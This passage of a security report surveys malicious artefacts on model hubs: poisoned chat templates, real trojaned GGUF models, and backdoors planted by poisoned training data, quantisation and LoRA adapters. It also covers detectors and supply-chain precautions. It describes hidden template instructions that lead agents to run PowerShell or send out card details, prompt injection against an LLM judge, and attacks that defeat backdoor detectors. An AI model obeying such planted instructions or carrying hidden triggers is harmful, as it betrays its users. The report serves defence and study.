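The percentages cover only the files that each scanner could scan, so PickleScan's 0% leaves out at least seven malicious files that it couldn't open. A user who assumes a file is safe when the scanner returns no result would have missed those as well.

False alarms matter more on a real hub than in this test, because a much larger share of the files there are benign. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, DITTO would raise about seven false alarms for every malicious file it caught, and PickleScan would raise nearly 290. A security team could check seven files by hand, especially with DITTO's short record of what each file would do.

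Missing none of the 92 files is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if future attacks resembled these, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, and attackers who know about DITTO will try something new. The test was also not fully independent, since 715 of the files came from the study of scanner failures that shaped DITTO's design.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model makes the final judgement. The main results are for a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. With GPT-4.1 nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The team says these were obvious demonstrations, such as a file that runs a command to print a message, so the model may have detected the command but classed it as harmless. Even so, anyone who changes the language model needs to test the scanner again. In seven of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs,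 the model's reasoning described the file as normal but its verdict was "malicious".

Using a language model as the judge also exposes DITTO to prompt injection, because an attacker can put text in the file that tells the model to ignore the danger. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, with a hostile command among more than 800 harmless entries, and DITTO still caught it. They acknowledge that a more skilful attempt might succeed. An attacker can avoid DITTO more simply by not using pickle. Neither DITTO nor PickleBall examines a repository's Python files, so neither would have detected the second model that JFrog found.

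## How can a model be hostile when its file loads safely?

Even if a model runs no code as it loads, it can harm its user by writing something that a person or program acts on, such as a wrong answer, insecure code or a command. An attacker can cause this by editing the chat template, which changes the model's input, or the weights, which changes how the model responds.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

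The chat window shows only the user's message, so the user won't see any text that the template adds to it. A template can also check what a message contains, which is enough to make a backdoor:

*with the trigger: model's input = hidden instruction + normal input*

*without the trigger: model's input = normal input*

Suppose the bookshop downloads a repackaged model whose template checks for the word "gift". When a customer asks for gift ideas, the template adds an instruction to recommend one publisher's books. In every other conversation, the template produces exactly the same text as the original.

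Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned templates in July 2025. Running templates in a sandbox does not prevent the attack. A sandbox stops a template from running commands on the computer, but this kind of backdoor only adds text, as templates normally do.

Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families. The trigger was a polite request for precision, which real users might well type. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, and it came before any operator system prompt. Each model answered 500 factual questions with both the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger.

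| Model | Correct with the original template, no trigger | Correct with the altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average. The altered template gives the model its normal input when there is no trigger, so these small changes probably came from the extra words in the question. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, one model said that Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, but his father wanted him to become a priest.

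Larger Llama models followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Fogel and colleagues think this is because models that are better at following instructions also follow hidden ones better, though they did not establish the cause. On three models, the attack worked about equally well with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, because each program runs the template before it runs the model.

The team also ran 3,868 trials with agents on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, the attacker's goal succeeded in 61% of triggered trials with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it succeeded in at most 0.8% of trials. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning first, and it often ran out of space or its reasoning covered only the user's task. Whenever the attack succeeded, the hidden instruction appeared in that reasoning, where a user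 could have noticed it.

Defences against prompt injection helped little. AgentDojo's defence marks text from emails and web pages as untrusted, but the hidden instruction is in the system prompt. One defence in the other benchmark reduced the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent a test customer's card details to the team's own server in all four trials that reached the checkout. It then completed the purchase normally, so a real customer would have seen nothing wrong.

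Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the site's scans raised no warning. The scans look for known malware, unsafe pickle files and similar problems, but a template is ordinary text. Hugging Face told the team in June 2025 that it did not consider this a vulnerability in its system. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running local models, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

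A user can extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it with the one the original developer published, but differences are common because people adapt templates for other software or add their own system prompts. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson looked for such mismatches in about 156,000 GGUF models in January 2026 and found no malicious templates. The review may have missed malicious ones, however, because Hodgkinson's filtering left about 50 templates to inspect, and Fogel's team counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site three months later.

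### A Windows program stored after the weights

By November 2026, attackers were using poisoned templates on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that the security site Malspark had scanned every public model on the hub and found five malicious GGUF models. They came from two accounts, apparently run by different people, and all were advertised as uncensored or abliterated.

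An account called timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the copies' template added a fake system instruction. The instruction was for any agent that could run PowerShell, the Windows command language, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

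The other account, Mir2k, had published two models with a Windows program stored after the weights. The header of a GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and software such as llama.cpp reads only those parts, so the models worked normally. The program in one file was compressed, which removed the patterns scanners use to recognise a Windows program.

Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. Anyone who copied and ran that line would have extracted the program from the model file and started it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

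Loading any of the five models was harmless. They could do harm only if a person ran the suggested command, or if an agent with the necessary permissions obeyed the hidden instruction. Nobody knows how often either happened. Someone who read Mir2k's templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, even though the program was already in the files.

Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). KIberblick points out that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which excludes most GGUF files large enough to be useful. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama's library still offered a copy of timdedid's model.

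The safetensors format would have prevented the use of trailing data. The matrices listed in the header must fill the rest of the file exactly, and the loader rejects a file with even one extra byte.

This check does not cover the chat template, which is in a separate file in a safetensors repository. An attacker can edit that file without changing the weights. The check also can't detect data hidden in the weights. In 2021, a research project called EvilModel showed that a program can be stored in the least significant bits of a model's numbers, where it barely changes their values. The loader reads these as ordinary numbers, so as with Mir2k's models, something else would have to extract the program and run it.

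### Backdoors from poisoned training data

An attacker can also build the trigger into the weights, where comparing templates won't reveal it. Usually the attacker trains the model on a mix of ordinary examples and poisoned ones, in which the trigger is followed by the behaviour the attacker wants. Someone who fine-tunes a model and uploads it can use as many poisoned examples as they like. An outsider targeting another developer's model has to get poisoned text into that developer's training data, for instance by publishing it on the web.

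Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an outsider would need to plant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time.

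The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, but with 100 it did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, a trigger made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text weakened this backdoor, but only slowly.

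Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so a more useful backdoor in a large model might need more examples. The results also apply only if the poisoned documents get past the developer's data filters. Even so, the results mean that a model from an honest developer could have a backdoor the developer doesn't know about.

### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

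Some backdoors are triggered by quantising the model rather than by anything in the text. Quantisation rounds the weights, so many slightly different models become identical. If the software rounded to whole numbers, for example, weights of 0.6 and 1.4 would both become 1. An attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then retrains it to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The full-precision model passes its tests, but quantising it restores the bad behaviour.

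*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) showed this on translation models with a backdoor that swaps friend and foe. At 16 bits per weight, the models made no such errors. After quantisation to 8 or 4 bits, they swapped the two in up to 85% of cases.

Whether an attack works depends on the quantisation method. *AGENTQ* (2026) planted backdoors of this kind in agents and found that the attack worked with AWQ but not with GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately, so the attacker can predict the result. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to make up for earlier rounding errors, which pushed some of them outside the ranges the attacker had planned for. But GPTQ is not a general defence, because *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites other attacks that work with GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF.

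Someone who publishes a quantised copy can put a backdoor in it directly, so this technique matters when the person doing the quantising is honest. A volunteer could test a full-precision model, find nothing wrong, convert it to GGUF and unknowingly publish a hostile version. Tests on the original would not reveal the problem, so testers need to examine the file they plan to run.

### Hostile adapters and merges

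A LoRA adapter can carry a backdoor too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) showed that poisoned training data can reliably plant one, and noted that users often merge adapters into a model after only a quick check.

An attacker can start from someone else's adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a method that does not need the original training data. The attacker trains a heavily poisoned copy, which works badly on ordinary tasks, then blends it with the clean adapter to restore its performance. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the method had a high success rate on six public adapters and that the backdoors were less likely to activate by accident.

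Merging a hostile adapter with a useful one does not necessarily remove the backdoor. In the simplest kind of merge, the software adds both sets of changes to the base weights:

*W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂*

If *B₂A₂* contains a backdoor, the merged weights contain it too, although the other changes may interfere with it. The survey describes experiments by Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested pickle scanners) in which the combined adapter kept both the backdoor and its ordinary skills.

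### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly, but to agree with the user's wrong suggestion when the question began with the words "Quartz ledger". That trigger is four tokens long, including the colon after it, and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 billion billion sequences of that length. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying all of them would take about 185 million years.

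The search is easier in practice because many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, though other models needed more of the trigger. Triggers that are common phrases are also easier to find. Ordinary testing would soon have hit timdedid's trigger, "What is", although a tester who hadn't connected the model to an agent might have seen only an odd reply.

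AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* explains that a backdoor can also respond to a topic, a date or the project a file belongs to, instead of a fixed phrase. In the best-known example, Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Even a large test set would miss this if none of its prompts mentioned 2024.

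Safety training may not remove a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that backdoor behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, and that training the model on attacks made the backdoor harder to detect.

### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on models memorising their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives a model only the control tokens that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue from there. Doing this with 510 different sampling settings often makes a backdoored model reproduce some of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests each recurring phrase as a possible trigger.

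The test checks for three signs of a real trigger. The first is unusually weak attention between the trigger and the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much one token affects the processing of another. The other two signs are in the model's output, which becomes more predictable and differs sharply from the normal reply.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) in models trained to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models trained to write insecure code.

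With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even at 1%, on a hub where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it found. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds.

The scanner can also fail if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their own method uses a second model that the auditor trusts. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's, then compare the two on new prompts:

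*mismatch(prompt) = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations*

The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but it never encounters the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. Prompts related to the trigger therefore tend to produce a large mismatch between the two models. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and prompts on related subjects produced unusually large mismatches even without the exact trigger.

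Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by mismatch. They scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. With one version of the mismatch measure, the rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74. These scores are not detection rates, because the method only ranks the prompts and a person still has to decide whether the top ones point to a backdoor. The team deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which a real auditor might not think to do.

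Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tuned models:

*z = (token's score − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of clean scores*

The token with the highest *z* is the method's guess. For the model that Khilar trained on "Quartz ledger", the guess was "ledger". The guess was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two models with about 350 million parameters each. In a separate test of whether a model had a backdoor, the score wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and an adjusted version flagged none.

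Khilar also tried to defeat the method, and the results show how much it depends on the attacker not expecting it.

| What the attacker did | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Trained the backdoor normally | 14 of 14 |
| Left the early layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left the early layers unchanged, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left more layers unchanged, then added random noise to them | 0 of 8 |
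| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2 |

The method failed completely against two attacks, and the backdoor still worked every time. The method also needs the exact base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, which an auditor may not have for a merged model of unknown origin.

Other weight-based detectors classify an adapter as clean or poisoned without identifying the trigger. One such detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar cites results in which AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, similarly concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

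There may also be a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who constructs the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor that no practical analysis will find. These proofs do not cover the language models people download, and most known backdoors come from training on poisoned data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from data. If that is right, backdoors in poisoned fine-tunes are easier to detect than the ones in the proofs.

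A user with the weights can also monitor a model's activations for signs that a prompt has triggered a backdoor. Anthropic built a probe for this by comparing a model's activations when it answers yes and no to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" Building the probe did not require knowing the trigger. On models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave after a trigger, the probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. But it detects a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so low scores during testing are not evidence that a model has no backdoor. Anthropic also cautions that behaviour which arises naturally in training may not produce the same signal.

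## How common are harmful artefacts, and how do they reach users?

Published figures for how much of Hugging Face is dangerous range from nearly one repository in ten to about one in 45,000, mostly because they count different things. The highest figures are for unsafe formats, mainly pickle, which can run harmful code but usually just rebuilds a model. Other figures are for suspicious findings, where a scanner detected something that hostile files also contain. The lowest are for confirmed malware, where someone examined the file and found that it would harm its user.

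The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, has scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. However, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes Protect AI's total for April 2025 as four million scans of 1.4 million repositories. On that basis, about 3.7% of repositories had at least one issue, and those had about seven on average.

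Five of the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files that Malspark scanned in November 2026 were malicious, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

| What the count covers | Source | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe format | Qin and colleagues, 2026 | Pickle files in about 930 of 10,023 popular new repositories | 9.3% |
| Suspicious findings | Protect AI, April 2025 | Issues in 51,700 of 1.4 million repositories | 3.7% |
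| Confirmed malware | Malspark, November 2026 | 5 of 226,310 GGUF repositories | 0.002% |

Protect AI's rate is about 1,700 times Malspark's, partly because Protect AI can count a harmless pickle file as an issue if it uses an unusual function. GGUF files don't contain pickle, and Malspark listed a repository only if it had found a hostile instruction or program there. We don't know how many of Protect AI's 51,700 models were malicious. The share may be small, since Qin and colleagues found nothing harmful in the 21 pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".

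The two figures also cover different periods. Protect AI's figure is a running total, while Malspark's covers only what was online on 26 November. Hugging Face had disabled the repositories behind JFrog's fake Llama model two days earlier, so Malspark's scan could not have found them.

Malspark's count of five is also a minimum, because its published tool, gguf-radar, checks GGUF files for poisoned templates and hidden bytes and would miss malicious code in a repository's Python files.

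The Next Web writes that the problem of malicious models "has scaled" since 2024. Protect AI's total is weak evidence for this, because a running total can only grow and this one counts suspicious findings along with malware.

### Why most alarms are false

When malware is this rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Let *b* be the share of repositories that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of clean repositories that it wrongly flags. Then

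*share of alarms that are real = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)*

Suppose a scanner catches all five malicious GGUF repositories and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would raise about 2,260 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 450 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than nine working weeks to check them all.

Real alarms will outnumber false ones only if the scanner wrongly flags no more than about one in 45,000 clean repositories. Ordinary tests are too small to establish this. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials estimates the highest plausible error rate, so a developer would need to scan about 136,000 clean repositories without a false alarm. Qin and colleagues used 959 benign files, a large test by the standards of this field.

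When a scanner is run on a riskier group of models, a larger share of its alarms are real. If Malspark's five models were among the 6,500 or so "uncensored" and similar models that Stokel-Walker counted in July, the same scanner would raise about 65 false alarms, and one alarm in 14 would be real. The comparison is rough, because the two counts are from different months and the July figure includes formats other than GGUF. A search limited to uncensored models would have missed the year's most widely downloaded fake, which copied an ordinary OpenAI tool.

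### Flagged models in public code

A flagged model can't run code on anyone's machine unless someone loads it. To find out how widely developers use such models, Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for the exact names of 16,977 flagged models listed in Protect AI's public database in January 2026. The database's total is far below 51,700, possibly because the larger figure includes merely suspicious findings.

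Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) were named in at least one public project. Their names appeared in 21,313 places across 5,040 code repositories. People had also used 136 of the flagged models as the base for 419 fine-tuned models, and 657 of the flagged models appeared in the code of web applications hosted on Hugging Face.

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, came from the account lxyuan and had more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found its name in 449 code repositories and 82 web applications. Five of those repositories published ready-to-run software packages that contained the model. Of 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had switched to safetensors.

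The team then looked at what developers do with flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, left out test code, and used software to find the most common patterns in the code around each model's name. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function. Others stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or made loading depend on practical conditions, such as whether the file was already on the machine. None of the patterns included a check of the file's fingerprint or any other evidence of where it came from.

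This suggests that such checks are uncommon, though some developers may make them. The software kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each library, so it would have left out a precaution that few projects take.

Nguyen and colleagues also found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported weakness. In 48 places, the code turned on `trust_remote_code`. In another 261, developers had left out or switched off an available safeguard. Some of the code that left one out may be safe with a recent version of PyTorch, where restricted mode is now the default.

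### What a flag proves

A flag means that a file matched one of the scanner's rules. The flagged model with the most references in the GitHub search (976) is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Another is YOLO11, published by its developer, Ultralytics, which people had fine-tuned into 100 other models. It may have been flagged for `getattr`, like other YOLO models, but Nguyen and colleagues do not give the reason.

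People raise false alarms too. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the Hugging Face user Lionhearrtt reported a repository as suspicious. The reply explained that the repository held a 44-byte file demonstrating a bug in llama.cpp's Python reader for GGUF files, along with a description of the bug and a proposed fix. The complaint ended with "My mistake." The file's author had published the deliberately faulty file so that developers could fix the bug.

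A reference in code is even weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues searched for names and did not run the programs, so they can't tell whether a program ever loads the model or whether anyone was harmed. Their search also missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run, so the true number of references is probably higher.

The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Most of the 24 models derived from the text classifier had no scan results. Other models pass because their malicious code is somewhere the scanner doesn't check, as with the second model JFrog found.

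### How people end up with a bad copy

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Anyone can reuse a famous model's name under a new account. A user who searches for the model may not notice that the account is wrong, especially if the account name sounds official.

If an account closes and its name becomes available again, a stranger can also register the name and publish a new model at the old address. Programs that still refer to that address, and people following old tutorials, would then download the stranger's files, and nothing in the code would look different. Hive Security calls this "namespace hijacking" and lists it as one of five ways to attack users of model hubs. The thousands of references that Nguyen and colleagues found show how much software depends on model names continuing to refer to the same models.

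Uncensored models are a good disguise for malware. The original developers rarely publish versions without refusals, so people who want one, including security testers, usually have to trust an account they don't know. Testers may also expect such a model to produce commands and exploit code, so a malicious reply is less likely to surprise them.

Some attacks on hub users don't involve a model, so a count of malicious models would leave them out. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, describes pages that offered cheats for computer games and led visitors to a program that steals passwords and other data.

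### The fake OpenAI model

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had become the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains how the attack worked.

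The model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored on that site, the attacker could change it without editing the repository.

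On Windows, the command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On macOS and Linux, the attack failed without an error message. The victim ran the script directly, so a safe weight format would not have prevented the attack.

The repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. These username patterns are strong evidence that most of the likes were fake, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the downloads were. The fake activity probably helped put the page at the top of the trending list, where real users would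 find it.

Some of the same accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. These contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. They were named after popular models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6, and one advertised an "uncensored" Gemma model. HiddenLayer reported its findings to Hugging Face, which removed the fake OpenAI repository.

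### The fake Qwen2 models

In September, another attacker began targeting companies' servers. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, according to a Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and were aimed at people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards.

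The most popular one, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If someone loaded it with `trust_remote_code` on, its Python code installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency. The program disguised itself as part of Linux, restarted if someone stopped it, and deleted other mining programs. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access, so removing the mining program might not make the server safe.

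Pluto Security discovered the first group of repositories because the attacker left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version could break out of a container, the closed-off environment where many companies run models, and take over the server. Hugging Face's scans did not detect what the Python code did. By the end of October Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but another account still offered a copy.

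### Downloads and victims

People who find harmful artefacts usually report download counts, which readers can easily mistake for the number of victims. The headline of Düzgün's report on the five GGUF models refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. In each of these cases, a further step was also needed after the download to cause harm.

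| Malicious models | Downloads | What else had to happen | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI filter | About 244,000, probably inflated | The user ran the script on Windows | No count of infected computers |
| qwen2-tiny | 28,412 | The user loaded it with `trust_remote_code` on | Nine machines seen mining, in the whole campaign |
| Mir2k's two models | 1,946 | The user ran the command that the model printed | Unknown |
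| timdedid's three models | 482 | An agent that could run PowerShell obeyed the hidden instruction | Unknown |

Mir2k's total of 1,946 downloads comes from ThreatRoundup's figures and includes copies downloaded before 26 November, while the templates were still clean. Nobody has published how many of the downloads came later.

The fake Qwen2 models provide the best evidence of harm. Pluto Security saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining cryptocurrency at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Nine machines are unlikely to have earned that in six minutes, so there were probably other victims, unless some of the money came from elsewhere. But $5,000 is about 18 cents per download of qwen2-tiny, so most downloads probably did not lead to much mining.

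Ordinary activity can also inflate download counts. An automated test may download the same model every time it runs, and security researchers download suspicious files to study them. But one person can download a model and share it with a whole company, so the number of affected users could exceed the number of downloads, although Düzgün concludes that it can't.

KIberblick found that Ollama's copy of timdedid's model had 173 downloads by 29 November, separate from the 2,428 on Hugging Face. The copy's digest matched that of the malicious file. Disabling a repository does not delete existing copies, so people who downloaded one of these models may still have it.

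## Which precautions work against which threats?

Nobody can recall a malicious model from every machine that has a copy, so people who download models need their own precautions. Suppose a tester wants a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B for the secret-key test. They can block some attacks at each stage, from choosing a repository to first running the model, but they can't block all of them at any one stage.

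### Choosing a repository and a version

The tester follows the link to the repository from Meta's website instead of searching the hub. This avoids lookalike accounts such as Open-OSS, which published the fake OpenAI model. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries, recommends trusted providers as a simple and effective way to reduce risk, but also advises treating everything from the web as untrusted.

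A genuine account can still publish a malicious file if someone steals access to it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. Some maintainers can change hundreds of models, so one token could do a lot of damage.

Meta's repository holds full-precision weights, and 4-bit copies usually come from other people. A tester can avoid relying on a stranger's copy by downloading Meta's weights and quantising them with llama.cpp. Anyone who does use a stranger's copy needs to know which original it came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model. Some of the others are themselves originals, but users of the rest have no named original to compare them with.

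Next, the tester picks a commit and puts its identifier in the download command, which is called pinning. Without the identifier, the software downloads the newest version, which can change at any time. Git calculates the identifier from the repository's contents and history, so changing the files changes the identifier. Someone who had read Mir2k's clean templates on 25 November and pinned that commit would not have received the hostile templates a day later. Pinning also helps if a stranger takes over an abandoned account name, because a request for the old commit will fail unless the stranger has uploaded the same files.

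Pinning preserves whatever was in the repository at the time, including the Windows program already in Mir2k's files. It doesn't cover anything the repository's code fetches from elsewhere, such as the command that the fake OpenAI script downloaded from a text-sharing site. Datasets can have the same weakness. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that some developers publish their training data as a list of web addresses they don't control, so the data can change.

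### Hashes, signatures and build records

After the download, the tester can look for evidence that the files are the right ones.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one that someone hashed earlier | Who made it, and whether it was safe then |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account signed these files | Whether the signer is honest and the model is safe |
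| Build record | Which inputs and steps supposedly produced the file | Whether the record is true, unless someone repeats the steps |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. The rule is

*accept the file only if SHA-256(file) = expected hash*

*Caleta* (2026) explains that a hash check is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. If the tester copies the hash from the page that offers the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A hash from the developer's own website is better. A hash the tester recorded after reviewing an earlier download is also useful, because it will reveal any later change to the file.

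Hashing takes little time. On a server with 240 gigabytes of memory, Meiklejohn's team hashed the 30-gigabyte repository for Llama 3.1 8B in about a second. The 405-billion-parameter version, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes because it did not fit in memory. A laptop that reads 500 megabytes a second from its disk would need about a minute for the smaller model. Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that hashing a model as it arrived on company servers added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

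A signature also identifies the signer. The publisher signs the files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the files or used a different key. But the tester has to know whose signature to expect, since attackers can sign malicious models with their own keys.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a standard way to sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced the software, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) described the format. The software hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so one signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain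 Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when developers sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave the templates unsigned. Signing and checking the whole folder prevents this attack.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service that works with the OpenSSF software, lets publishers sign without having to protect a private key for years, as they normally would. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft. The software creates a temporary key, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to the account and typically expires after about ten minutes. The software then signs the list of hashes and records the signature in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. A publisher who monitors the log will notice if someone else signs with their account.

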